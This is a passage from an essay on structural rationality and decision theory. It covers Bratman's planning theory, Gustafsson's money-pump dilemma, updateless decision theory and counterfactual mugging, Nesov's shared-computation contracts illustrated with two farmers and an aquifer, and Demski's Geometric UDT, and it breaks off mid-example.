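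Once someone intends to catch the nine o'clock train, she has less left to decide. She has to find a way to the station, and she can dismiss a meeting at ten to nine without weighing its merits. She also needs to intend whatever steps she thinks are necessary to catch the train. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that someone who fails to do this violates a requirement of coherence, and that the requirement implies nothing about what she has reason to do. She could satisfy it either by setting off for the station or by giving up the trip. So a plan can organise a person's choices even if making it gives her no reason to carry it out.

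Plans are useful only if people don't constantly reconsider them. But someone who never reconsiders a plan to take the train will go to the station even after hearing about a rail strike. Bratman therefore judges people's habits of reconsidering rather than each occasion separately. A good habit might be to reconsider a plan only when an important assumption behind it turns out to be false. Someone with a good habit will sometimes miss a better option that reconsidering would have revealed, but Bratman doesn't count this as irrational.

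This theory fits the clarinettist's case. An intention to become a musician could have settled the choice between law and music, which her preferences left open. The later legal offer gave her no new reason to reconsider that intention, and she could have kept to it without acting against any preference.

Bratman's theory gives less support to the resolute chooser in the dice game, who does act against a forward-looking preference. In later work he discussed a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she gets the money in the morning whether or not she goes on to drink it. A fully resolute person would form the intention and then drink. Bratman thought drinking would be irrational, because by then it would do her no good. He accepted that a person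 should sometimes keep to a plan against a passing preference, but mainly when she can foresee that she would regret giving in. This applies to someone tempted to spend her retirement savings, but not to the player in the dice game, who would regret taking the million only if she learned that the coin would have landed heads.

### Nida-Rümelin on patterns of action

Julian Nida-Rümelin, a German philosopher, applies a similar idea to unplanned conduct. On his account of structural rationality, an act is rational if it fits into a pattern of action that the agent endorses, even if another act would have had better results on that occasion. A teacher with forty essays to mark might prefer to skim the last one, and doing so would do little harm. But she wants to be a teacher who reads every essay with the same care, and reading this one carefully is part of that.

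Nida-Rümelin argues in *Die Vielfalt guter Gründe und die Theorie praktischer Rationalität* that people have many kinds of good reasons for acting, and that the usual theories of practical rationality can't accommodate them. Some of these reasons come from acting as a teacher, a judge or a friend. In a 2019 book, he argues that acts belonging to a social role aren't irrational just because nobody can find a maximising rule behind them. He also rejects attempts to save the maximising view by adding a preference for the good of others.

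Nida-Rümelin does not reject the axioms of decision theory, however. An example in the style of the economist Amartya Sen shows how he can keep them. A polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but leaves the last one for someone else. She seems to prefer an apple to nothing in the first case and nothing to an apple in the second, so no single ranking of the two fits her choices. Sen concluded that some principles of decision theory had to go. Nida-Rümelin replies that her options have been described in too little detail, since taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. With fuller descriptions, a single ranking fits her choices, and she may even have a utility function. But she isn't polite in order to maximise it, and the function only describes the choices she makes out of politeness.

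So Nida-Rümelin disagrees with the standard view mainly about what makes choices coherent, and less about whether a utility function can describe them. His solution has the same weakness as adding regret to the Allais gambles, unless the patterns a person endorses limit which differences count. But people often endorse patterns that conflict. A teacher may want to read every essay carefully and also be home for dinner, and structural rationality doesn't determine which pattern the teacher should follow.

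### Gustafsson's dilemma

In the last part of *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks how a resolute agent is supposed to carry out its plan. Suppose the player in the dice game has rolled a 5. She planned to take the coin toss, but looking ahead she would rather have the sure million. If she takes the coin toss while still preferring the million, she acts against her preference. If she now prefers the coin toss, making the plan has changed her preferences. Gustafsson thinks neither answer helps her.

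He argues that acting against her preference is irrational because the preference already reflects everything she cares about, including any value she places on keeping to plans. McClennen's defenders can reply that the plan has served her well, since without it she would be facing the coin toss with $100 less. But this reply compares the coin toss with an outcome that is no longer possible. She is now choosing between the coin toss and the million, and she prefers the million.

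Changing her preferences would keep her $100 safe, but Gustafsson regards this as a concession, because if she has to replace her preferences to avoid a loss, there was probably something wrong with them. He adds that making a plan that changes her preferences is a further option that the original decision tree didn't include. If we add it, we can also attach a cost high enough to deter her, and her original problem returns. This second argument is weaker, because a seller could charge her for making up her mind only if he could tell that she had done so.

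She might instead say that she can't depart from a plan once she has one. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of what people can do. Someone who has decided to refuse dessert, for example, can still eat it.

Rabinowicz takes a position between the two sides. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), he accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute. He suggests that rationality is local for actions, so each choice should be judged by itself. He also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. If we judge choices only one at a time, it is harder to explain why a loss spread over several of them must show that the agent made a mistake.

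### Preferences about whole plans

Another way out of the dilemma is to say that the player's preferences were always about whole plans. Before the roll, she preferred a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. After rolling a 5, she still does, and she takes the coin toss to carry out the plan she prefers. She neither acts against a preference nor changes one. Machina's parent, who is content to give Abigail the treat, is in the same position.

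Gustafsson discusses a related proposal, on which the player cares about having kept to her plan. He objects that her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and that having once decided on something is no reason to do it. But *On Money-Pump Arguments* points out that his case against resoluteness assumes that only the rest of the decision tree matters, which resolute choosers deny. The objection therefore doesn't show that preferences about whole plans are irrational, though it does give anyone who has them some reason to explain why a roll of 1 or 2 that didn't happen should affect what she does after a 5.

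In the 2026 discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*, Thornley put Gustafsson's dilemma to the author, who replied with the example of an investor who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over the long run. The author thought she escaped both sides of the dilemma because she judges whole strategies by their growth rate and this preference never changes.

Suppose the investor can bet repeatedly on a fair coin, gaining 50% of her stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. If she always stakes everything, her expected wealth rises by 5% a round, since 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long series of bets she will almost certainly be ruined. Staking a quarter of her wealth each time gives the fastest long-run growth. A win and a loss then multiply her wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125.

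This investor has a stable plan, but several readers doubted that she violates independence. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would make the same bets. The investor would also stake a quarter again after any run of wins or losses, even if she thought only about the future. One reader observed that the essay never describes a case where she keeps to a strategy she would reject if she reconsidered it, so her example doesn't show that anyone needs to be resolute.

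The author answered that the investor doesn't always use logarithms. When gains add up instead of compounding, she values each dollar equally, so her choice between two gambles can depend on what kind of process they belong to. Another reader replied that for small bets using the logarithm leads to almost the same choices, and that for large ones ignoring risk could ruin her. Even if the author is right, the dilemma returns when a compounding process might have followed but chance has ruled it out. We still need a reason for the investor to keep judging her options as if that process were possible. Calling her preference a preference about whole strategies repeats Machina's answer without giving a new reason to accept it.

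Thoma offers a better reason, based on what the agent ultimately wants. If the player in the dice game values gambles for their own sake, nobody can show that she is irrational. If what matters is the gambles open to her now, she is right to take the million after rolling a 5, but if it is the gambles that were open at the start, she is right to take the coin toss. But if people can value gambles in this way, very little is irrational. Someone who loved certainty enough could rationally choose a sure $1 over a gamble that pays either $2 or $3.

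Thoma therefore advises defenders of expected utility to say that only outcomes matter for their own sake, and that gambles are ways of getting them. On this view, the sophisticated player clearly makes a mistake, because she ends up $100 poorer whatever happens. But she also no longer has to act on her preference for the sure million over the coin toss. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who wants only cookies and can swap 40 of them for an even chance of 100. It could reasonably accept or refuse, since neither choice is obviously a better way to pursue cookies. If the sure million and the coin toss are likewise both reasonable ways to pursue money, the player can take the coin toss against her current preference and still be pursuing what she wants.

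Gustafsson would reply that if she prefers the million all things considered, she should not choose the coin toss. Thoma's argument still answers the first half of the dilemma well for people whose preferences violate independence, because they override only a preference between gambles. It helps the academic with three contracts much less. To avoid paying the dean, she has to refuse an assistant professorship that she prefers to her current job, and no gamble is involved. Someone tempted to spend her retirement savings is in a similar position if, at that moment, she really wants the money now more than she wants it later. Keeping to a plan is therefore a stronger defence of violating independence than of having preferences that go in circles or change over time.

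## One policy chosen for every situation

A resolute agent carries out a plan it has already made, but agents often face choices they haven't planned for. Garrabrant's couple dealt with this by asking what they would have agreed to beforehand. An updateless agent does the same in every situation. It works out which policy looks best from the standpoint it had before its observations, then follows that policy in its current situation. When it picks the policy, it still considers possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Garrabrant and others argue that such an agent doesn't need a utility function.

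An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the essay that introduced the idea, Wei Dai imagines an agent that states the probability of red before each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls, aiming for the best average score for accuracy. The best policy is to say 5/10 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red or 5/9 if it was white. An agent that revised its beliefs after each draw would give the same answers. The two agents' choices can differ when the payoff in one possibility depends on what the agent would do in another.

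### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, which never lies and can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent Z dollars only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed tails.

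| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Gain Z | Lose $100 |
| Refuse if asked | Nothing | Nothing |

A forward-looking agent considers only the last column. The coin has already landed, so the agent can either lose $100 or keep it, and it refuses to pay however large the prize was. An updateless agent compares the two rows. In Nesov's version the prize Z is $10,000. Paying is therefore worth an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays.

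If the agent had known about the game in advance, it could have signed a contract agreeing to forfeit $1,000 for refusing to pay. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game too late, so a resolute agent has no earlier plan to carry out. He also stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again, so it can't be paying for the sake of its reputation. He grants that paying seems absurd under these conditions.

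One reader offered a more familiar case. While you are out, a friend spends $100 of his own money to buy you one of the last two tickets in a draw for $10,000, and the other ticket wins. Many people would pay him back. But another reader pointed out that a friend's goodwill, unlike Omega's, is worth something.

The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version of the game. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases gains $9,900 either way. A forward-looking agent refuses in both cases, because paying now can't change what it would have done in the other case. It wins nothing, so its strategy is dominated. The standard argument uses forward-looking choice to show that other agents waste money, but here forward-looking choice causes the loss.

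Whether paying Omega is the best policy depends on what the agent believed at the start. Another reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would refuse Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. An updateless agent that started with a higher estimate of *p* will refuse Omega, even after meeting Omega and seeing no sign of No-mega.

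### Three ways to score a policy

An updateless agent has to compare whole policies, but it can score them in different ways. The smallest prize for which it would pay depends on the scoring rule.

If its utility is simply the amount of money it gains, it pays when

0.5 × Z − 0.5 × 100 > 0,

so Z must be more than $100.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a more cautious family of rules, called risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by some function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, the agent pays when

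−100 + 0.5² × (Z + 100) > 0,

so Z must be more than $300.

An agent with $1,000 whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth pays when

0.5 × log(1,000 + Z) + 0.5 × log(900) > log(1,000).

This is the same as (1,000 + Z) × 900 > 1,000,000, so Z must be more than about $111.

When the prize is $250, the agents with linear and logarithmic utility pay, but the agent that squares probabilities refuses. All three are updateless, but only the first two maximise expected utility. The squaring rule violates independence, and in the Allais gambles it leads to a pair of choices that no expected utility maximiser can make. Suppose nothing, one million and five million dollars have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The sure million scores 1, and the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent takes the sure million. In the other pair, an 11% chance of one million scores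 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and a 10% chance of five million scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent chooses the chance of five million.

Judging policies as wholes can make this agent less cautious than it looks. Suppose it expects two of Omega's offers, each with its own coin and a $250 prize, and won't know how one turned out when it answers the other. Paying in just one scores −100 + 0.25 × 350 = −12.5, which is worse than refusing both. But paying in both gives a 25% chance of gaining $500, a 50% chance of gaining $150 and a 25% chance of losing $200. The score is

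−200 + 0.75² × 350 + 0.25² × 350 = 18.75,

so the agent pays both times. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses a more general result from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent that isn't fond of risk and faces many separate gambles of limited size should come close to following the averages, even if it rejects independence. The essay objects that this holds only where gains add up, not where they compound. Where it does hold, an agent that plans for its whole life at once may be hard to tell from an expected utility maximiser.

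### Garrabrant's case against utility

In 2022 Garrabrant wrote that the concept of expected utility maximisation is a mistake. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes that an agent that observes something stops caring about the possibilities in which it would have observed something else.

His example is the switch in Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The chooser pays a penny to select the gamble before a coin toss and another to go back to the sure million after it. It pays the second penny because it has, in Yudkowsky's words, "observed the coin and updated on its state".

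Garrabrant objects to the updating. Before the toss, an updateless chooser with the same preferences compares three policies: leave the switch alone, pay once for the gamble, or pay for the gamble and then pay again to undo it. The third is worse than the first however the coin lands. The chooser likes the second best, so it pays one penny and doesn't touch the switch again. It violates independence, but it gets the gamble it wanted for that penny.

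Garrabrant rejects updating because he wants agents to be reflectively stable, meaning that they would not choose to rebuild themselves to decide differently. A forward-looking agent is not stable in this sense, because if it heard about Omega's game before the toss, it would want to turn itself into an agent that pays. Garrabrant admits that decision theory becomes messy and confusing without updating, but he thinks stability matters more. Once he gives up updating, he loses the argument for independence, and without independence he sees no reason to expect a cardinal utility function. He claims only that rational agents don't have to have one.

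He also thinks the argument bears on predictions about AI. He doubts that machine-learning systems will be updateless, at least by the time people lose control of them. But a system that could inspect and rewrite itself might quickly become reflectively stable. The reasons people give for expecting such a system to develop a utility function would then equally be reasons to expect it to become updateless, in which case it might never develop a utility function.

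The best candidate for an exception to "every argument" is Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of independence, *On The Independence Axiom*. It describes a perfect reasoner who picks one complete plan covering every conceivable situation, which is very close to an updateless agent's position. Fallenstein argues that if one result of an experiment would make a course of action look better, and the other would make it look no worse, it should already look better before the result is known.

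The agent that squares probabilities breaks this principle. Suppose it draws one of a hundred tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, and tickets 1 to 11 let it choose between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. With the same utilities as before, a plan to take the sure million scores 1 and a plan to gamble scores 0.9901, so the agent plans to take the million. But on tickets 1 to 11 alone, it would rate the gamble higher, at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the million, and the choice makes no difference on the other tickets.

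*On The Independence Axiom* answers Fallenstein by saying that real agents live through time and can't survey all possible histories from outside. An updateless agent can't give that answer, because it does survey them all from one standpoint. Its better answer, which supports Garrabrant, is that the gamble looks better on tickets 1 to 11 only to someone who has stopped counting the other 89. Fallenstein's principle therefore makes the agent imagine updating, which it never actually has to do. Being updateless permits the agent to count those 89 tickets, but it still has to explain why they should affect its choice when they pay the same either way.

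### Nesov's single decision

Nesov goes further, arguing that coherence is a relation between decisions and so requires more than one. A forward-looking agent makes a new decision in each situation, and the demand that these decisions fit together pushes its preferences into the form of expected utility. An updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy, so nothing forces its preferences into any particular form.

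In Omega's game, the agent picks "pay" from a list of two policies, which doesn't show how it would rank a third. To test whether its preferences satisfy independence, we would have to ask what it would choose from many different lists. Nesov says this amounts to imagining that someone bans most of the policies after the agent's preferences are settled but just before it decides, and that the agent then updates on which ones are left. Nothing like that happens to the agent. Hammond's theorem requires a rule that covers every logically possible decision tree, but Nesov thinks an updateless agent only ever faces one tree.

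This removes a reason to expect the agent to maximise expected utility, but it isn't evidence that the agent does anything else. Any single choice is consistent with maximising expected utility, if only because an agent indifferent between all outcomes could have made it. The argument is also about an agent that already exists and whose initial beliefs are fixed. A designer might give many agents the same preferences but different initial beliefs, so that each chooses from a different list of gambles. The designer could reasonably want their choices to be consistent with one another, even though each agent makes only one.

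Nesov thinks that any theory of decision should include some kind of coherence, and that updatelessness has no concept of it. An updateless agent's actions all come from one policy, but they may look senseless individually, as when it gives Omega $100 for nothing. In his view, expected utility theory also has a serious flaw, because it updates when it shouldn't. He concludes, "Expected utility is no more a mistake than updatelessness." His own remedy is to look for coherence in a computation that several separate decisions share.

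### Whether independence really fails

Counterfactual mugging can look like a direct counterexample to independence. One reader of Garrabrant's comment put the argument roughly this way. Let P be paying, N refusing, and M the prize for being someone who pays. N alone is better than P alone, but an even chance of P or M is better than an even chance of N or M, so adding M reverses the preference.

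As the same reader noticed, M isn't the same thing in the two mixtures. It is worth Z dollars when combined with P but nothing when combined with N, so the independence axiom doesn't apply. Described properly, the choice is between getting nothing for certain and an even chance of gaining Z dollars or losing $100. An agent with linear utility prefers the gamble whenever Z is more than 100, and it still satisfies independence.

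Dai had raised a similar doubt in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), shortly before introducing updateless decision theory. Dai argued that the reasoning behind Independence fails when people are unsure where they are within a single world. Independence seems reasonable because only one possible world is actual, so what would have happened in the others shouldn't matter. But suppose someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. If only one vaccine works and you want at least one of you to be immune, you should press C. But "I get vaccine A" has no utility by itself, because its value depends on which vaccine the other person gets.

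Nesov replied that the problem extends to uncertainty of any kind, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade. For example, suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents will exist, and each could produce either one unit of what it wants or three units of what the other wants. Before the toss, each can expect half a unit if both would produce what they themselves want, but one and a half units if both would produce what the other wants. Nesov called independence an approximation that fails once agents can reason about each other across possible worlds.

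A critic answered that anyone whose possible futures interact is "just not representing them correctly". The same critic would refuse to pay Omega, arguing that the game is over. We can reject that advice and still accept the point about representation. If the outcomes in Dai's example are "at least one of us is immune" and "neither of us is", pressing C has the highest expected utility. Both agents in Nesov's trade also gain when we take ordinary averages. These examples show that we can't always assign utilities to what happens in one place or one branch, but they don't show that preferences over fully described lotteries must violate independence.

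So an agent can stop updating and still satisfy independence. *On The Independence Axiom* is therefore too quick to treat updating and independence as formally the same thing. A violation of independence has to come from how the agent scores its policies, as it does for the agent that squares probabilities.

Another commenter objected to Garrabrant from the opposite direction, arguing that an updateless agent must already accept independence because it would otherwise be inconsistent over time. That inference is right only for agents that score their options afresh after each observation. Hammond's proof requires forward-looking choice as well as consistency, and an updateless agent is consistent without looking only forward. For example, if the agent that squares probabilities draws ticket 5, it takes the sure million, as it planned to. If it had scored its options afresh after the draw,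 it would have taken the gamble, and an agent that foresaw this might have paid to lock in the million.

### Expected utility as a placeholder

If updatelessness undermines the case for utility functions, it is odd that the theories built on it all use them. A reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior beliefs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

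EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E).

Here *f* is a policy, E is a way the world might go, M(*f*, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows *f*, and the sum runs over every E. The agent finds the policy with the highest total once, before considering any input, and then looks up the action that policy assigns to the input it receives.

Dai never claimed to have derived this. *Towards a New Decision Theory* calls expected utility "a temporary placeholder" for a better way of handling mathematical uncertainty, the agent's uncertainty about what follows logically from its own choice. In 2026 Dai wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found one.

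The placeholder also does less than it seems to. Dai's agent can assign a utility to a whole list of histories, with one history for each way the world might be. If the agent cares about what happens in each world separately, this reduces to the usual probabilities and utilities, but it doesn't have to care that way. For Omega's game, it could give the pair "gain Z on heads, lose $100 on tails" a utility of −100 + 0.25 × (Z + 100), which is what the squaring rule gives. It would then maximise expected utility over lists of histories while violating independence in its choices between ordinary gambles.

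Functional decision theory, a related theory that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, also has agents maximise expected utility. It scores outcomes as its older rivals do, but differs from them on what an agent should suppose when it imagines choosing differently. Garrabrant suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares never reconsidered what their new outlook meant for preferences. A more charitable explanation is that keeping the same scoring rule makes it easier to see where the theories disagree. In Omega's game, for example, two agents with linear utility behave differently for any prize over $100 if only one of them updates, and the scoring rule can't explain the difference because both agents use the same one.

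Garrabrant suggests giving an updateless agent a ranking of lotteries that is complete and transitive but need not satisfy independence. Each policy leads to some lottery, and the agent adopts the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. The agent would still have an ordinal utility function over its policies, but it might have no cardinal one for comparing gambles.

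## Decisions linked by a computation they share

A rule about past options, a committee's procedure, a plan and a policy each influence many decisions, so someone who sees a few of them can often predict the rest. Nesov holds a minimal version of the structural view. He thinks decisions fit together when the same computation influences all of them, even if the agents making them want quite different things.

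Coherent actions carry information about one another. If someone gives three apples for two bananas, she probably won't give three bananas for two apples. The link can also come from something the agent has seen. A juggler wearing goggles that may or may not swap left and right has to move each hand one way if the goggles swap the image and another way if they don't. An observer who thinks the two cases equally likely can't predict either hand at first, but after seeing the left hand move, she can predict the right. The hands share one bit of mutual information. If they moved independently, they would be uncoordinated half the time.

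Sharing information isn't enough for coherence, because two hands that always make the wrong move together also share one bit. The amount of shared information also depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who knows which goggles the juggler is wearing learns nothing about the right hand by watching the left, though the juggling is just as good.

In his unfinished notes *Terminers*, Mateusz Bagiński looks for the structures that create such links. A terminer, from the Latin for "end", is anything that connects an agent's ends directly to suitable means, such as an intention, promise, contract, policy or habit. Beliefs and desires don't qualify because they only limit what an agent will consider, whereas an intention, as Bratman argued, settles what the agent will do. The notes don't explain which terminers prevent waste, and not all of them do, since a habit of accepting every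 trade would also qualify.

### Contracts and adjudicators

Nesov calls the shared computation a contract. It is usually small, and two or more agents can each run it or work out its results. Each agent lets the contract influence a narrow part of its behavior. The agent may consider general features of the contract, such as its goal, but commits to it before knowing which actions the contract will prescribe. The contract then computes a policy for all the places where it has influence, and each agent does what the policy prescribes for its own circumstances.

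This can work without communication because a computation has the same result wherever it runs. As Nesov points out, 23 + 17 is 40 no matter who does the sum or why. An agent's reasons determine whether it gives a contract any influence, but they don't change the contract's conclusions.

Nesov's everyday examples are laws, social norms and moral principles. A norm against lying affects what thousands of strangers say, and in the same way, though it doesn't determine their careers. He compares this to an updateless policy, which coordinates a single agent across the situations it might face.

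Some contracts are themselves agents, which Nesov calls adjudicators. Two agents that have no contact can coordinate through an adjudicator if each understands it, and it may be much simpler than either of them. The adjudicator decides what to do knowing that it acts through both. Accounts of coordination without contact usually have each agent model the other in detail instead, which is hard if both are large and complicated.

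Contracts also address a practical problem with updatelessness. Two instances of the same agent may have different amounts of computing power. One may be able to work out the best overall policy while the other can't, but both may still be able to work out a small contract. Nesov therefore prefers many contracts of limited scope to one policy for everything. He adds that an updateless agent makes good use of the links between its own instances, but agents that have never considered each other must first create a link by letting the same computation influence their decisions.

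### Two farms and one aquifer

Suppose two farmers, Mara and Tom, can pump water from the same aquifer and have no contact during the growing season. Each week, rain falls on exactly one of their farms, with each equally likely. Pumping earns a farm $800 if it gets no rain that week and $200 if it does. If both farms pump, the water level drops and each loses $150.

Left to themselves, both farmers always pump. The one who had rain still gains $200 − $150 = $50 by pumping, and the other gains $650, so they average $350 a week.

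Now suppose both farmers install the same program and let it control their pumps. The program is an adjudicator whose only goal is to keep water in the ground. The farmers haven't worked out what it will do, but they know it never chooses a policy that would reduce its users' average income below what it was before. It has four policies to compare.

| Policy for both farms | Farm without rain | Farm with rain | Average | Pumps running |
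|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pump | $650 | $50 | $350 | 2 |
| Pump only without rain | $800 | $0 | $400 | 1 |
| Pump only with rain | $0 | $200 | $100 | 1 |
| Never pump | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |

Never pumping would save the most water, but the farmers would earn nothing and wouldn't have installed the program. Only the first two policies leave them no worse off, and the second uses less water. So each copy of the program checks its own rain gauge and runs the pump only if its farm has had no rain. Anyone who sees one pump running can tell that the other is off.

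The farmers care about money and the program about the aquifer, yet both do better than before. Nesov therefore thinks a contract's values can differ from those of the agents that follow it. The contract can achieve nothing without the agents, so they influence it by deciding whether to sign. Two companies in a dispute may likewise accept an arbitrator who cares only about the law.

When rain has fallen on Mara's farm, she could earn another $50 by overriding the program. But if she and Tom followed it only when they liked the answer, they would both pump every week and average $350 again. Mara couldn't have solved the problem by choosing a good policy on her own. If she pumps only when it hasn't rained while Tom always pumps, she averages (650 + 0)/2 = $325 and he averages (800 + 50)/2 = $425.

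### Whether the other party will comply

These figures also show the hardest part of Nesov's proposal. Mara earns $25 a week more by ignoring the program whatever Tom does: $350 instead of $325 if he ignores it, and $425 instead of $400 if he follows it. She can gain by following it only if her choice is linked to Tom's. His compliance is worth $75 a week to her and her own costs her $25, so for her to gain, he must be over 33 percentage points more likely to comply if she does than if she doesn't.

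One critic asked Nesov how anyone could know that a large, opaque agent would follow a contract, when it might ignore the contract and leave the other party with wasted resources. Agents that meet repeatedly can inspect the contracts they offer one another, but agents without contact have no chance to do this.

Nesov replied that the followers don't have to work out who else will comply. Evidence about compliance is useful only if the contract can take it into account, so the reasoning should happen in the contract. This doesn't require understanding any particular agent. An assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough parties join, requires a rough estimate of how many potential signatories there are, but not their identities.

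The reply explains how a contract should deal with uncertainty about its followers, but doesn't solve Mara's problem. Before she installs the program, she has to judge whether her decision is linked to Tom's, and she can't leave that judgement to a program she hasn't yet agreed to follow. Another reader thought contracts might help start cooperation among agents that were already fairly nice, but would not solve the general problem. Nesov answered that contracts describe coordination once agents have established it, and that the central question is how they should establish it.

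Game theorists have a well-defined device, the mediator, that comes close to a contract. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models in games where self-interest and cooperation conflict, players can delegate their move to a mediator whose action depends on how many of them have delegated. Suppose a mediator for the farmers pumps only when there is no rain if both delegate, and always pumps for a farmer who delegates alone. If Tom delegates, Mara averages $400 by delegating too and at most $350 otherwise. If he doesn't delegate and always pumps, she gets $350 by delegating and can't do better on her own. The mediator makes delegating safe, but only because it can see who has delegated, which agents without contact can't do. The players also know the mediator's rule before they delegate, whereas Nesov's agents commit without knowing what their contract will decide.

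The same critic asked Nesov to apply the idea to a case in which civilisation has split into regions that can no longer affect one another. You learn that Omega, in another region, will give $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. You care about charity, so should you burn the money, and what is the contract? Nesov said the contract is the fact that Omega has made this offer and you know about it. That fact leads you to burn the money and Omega to donate. He conceded that calling it a contract adds little here, because the fact already settles what to do. He thinks the idea is more useful when the contract involves computing an answer from the details of a situation, as the farmers' program does.

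Nesov also expects contracts to prevent commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a tough demand before the other can. If two agents bind themselves to an adjudicator whose decision neither knows, neither can use the commitment to press a demand. Ngo suggested something similar for agents that make only symmetric commitments. A reader objected that this assumes the problem away, because agents could still race over whether to accept symmetry.

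Nobody has yet turned these ideas into a formal theory. There is no agreed definition of when two agents run the same computation or of how much influence they give it, and nobody has proved that agents with the right contracts avoid dominated strategies. Nesov has called the notion of listening to computations too undeveloped to support a clear argument. He also uses the word "contract" so broadly that a belief counts as a contract between a mind and whatever it studies. A theory with that definition would also need to distinguish the shared computations that make decisions coherent from those that only make them similar.

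### Companies and separate contracts

Nesov thinks contracts make Ngo's coalitional agency unnecessary. An agent doesn't have to consist of subagents, because it can choose which other agents, real or hypothetical, to listen to, and then act as a coalition of them would want.

Ngo replied that one could just as well remove companies from economics, because employees could make separate contracts with one another. A company of 100 people has 4,950 pairs of colleagues but may have a single personnel policy for all of them. Employees also fight over that policy, and such fights are hard to understand by looking only at individuals. Ngo added that even deciding what counts as one individual means grouping some parts together.

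Nesov answered that he objected only to defining individuals as companies. The two views overlap, since a personnel policy is a contract in his sense. They differ over whether a theory should begin with the group or with whatever its members follow.

Ngo has also made his own proposal, which is similar to using an adjudicator. Two agents facing a long, complicated interaction, with too many opportunities for cheating to list in advance, could agree to follow the advice of a third person they both trust. They don't have to consult this person if both can predict the advice. If they can't communicate, they need to pick the same person independently, so they should choose an obvious candidate even if someone else would give better advice. Members of the same religion, for example, might choose its central figure. Ngo sees updateless choice as a special case, in which each agent follows the advice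 it would give if it forgot which of the two it was.

In *Notes on Compositional Agency*, Bagiński conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people can't communicate well enough to share complicated values, so they fall back on the simplest goal they can all expect one another to have, which is to keep the group going. His example is communist states that turned to nationalism because it helped them become strong. The evidence is weak, partly because groups that didn't try to survive are less likely to be around to study. But if he is right, a contract simple and obvious enough for huge numbers of strangers to find independently may serve few of the things they care about. Written laws avoid some of this difficulty because people can read them.

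### Decisions that should not work against each other

The AI researcher Abram Demski thinks of an agent as a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose. In his view, this shared purpose is why agents don't usually work against themselves. Good advice to an agent should therefore not set its decisions against one another.

Demski uses this idea to argue against a popular compromise between forward-looking and updateless theories. According to the compromise, the two don't conflict, because forward-looking theories are about which act is best now and updateless theories are about which policy is best to have. Demski objects that if we judge each decision separately, we overlook what makes them the decisions of one agent.

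One way to make the test precise is to treat each decision point as a party with its own interests and require the choices to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other combination would be better for some decision points and worse for none. In the symmetrical version of Omega's game, the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails are both better off if both pay, so advice to refuse fails the test. Advice that the sophisticated chooser pay the $100 fee also fails, because her earlier and later selves would both prefer the same coin toss without the fee.

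In the original game, an agent passes whether it pays or refuses. Paying costs the agent that sees tails $100 and benefits only the agent that sees heads. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse because it cares about the actual world and not the one where the coin landed the other way. For such an agent, seeing the coin settles part of what it should care about, so its uncertainty about the coin is partly moral. He suggests that an agent will update on everything if it treats every fact this way, and will be fully updateless if it has no moral uncertainty. He admits that he hasn't fully worked this out.

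Pareto-optimality rules out waste, but it doesn't guarantee a shared purpose. Suppose one decision point has a utility function that ranks an open window above a shut one, and another has the reverse ranking. Both positions of the window are Pareto-optimal, since any change that raises one utility lowers the other. So we still need some account of why certain decisions belong to the same agent.

### Puppies, rainbows and a fair prior

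In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski develops a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in which decision points can in effect pursue different goals. The essay is about an updateless machine that has to learn what people value. The machine begins with two equally likely hypotheses, that people value puppies and that they value rainbows, and will soon find out which is true. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Whatever people don't value is worth nothing.

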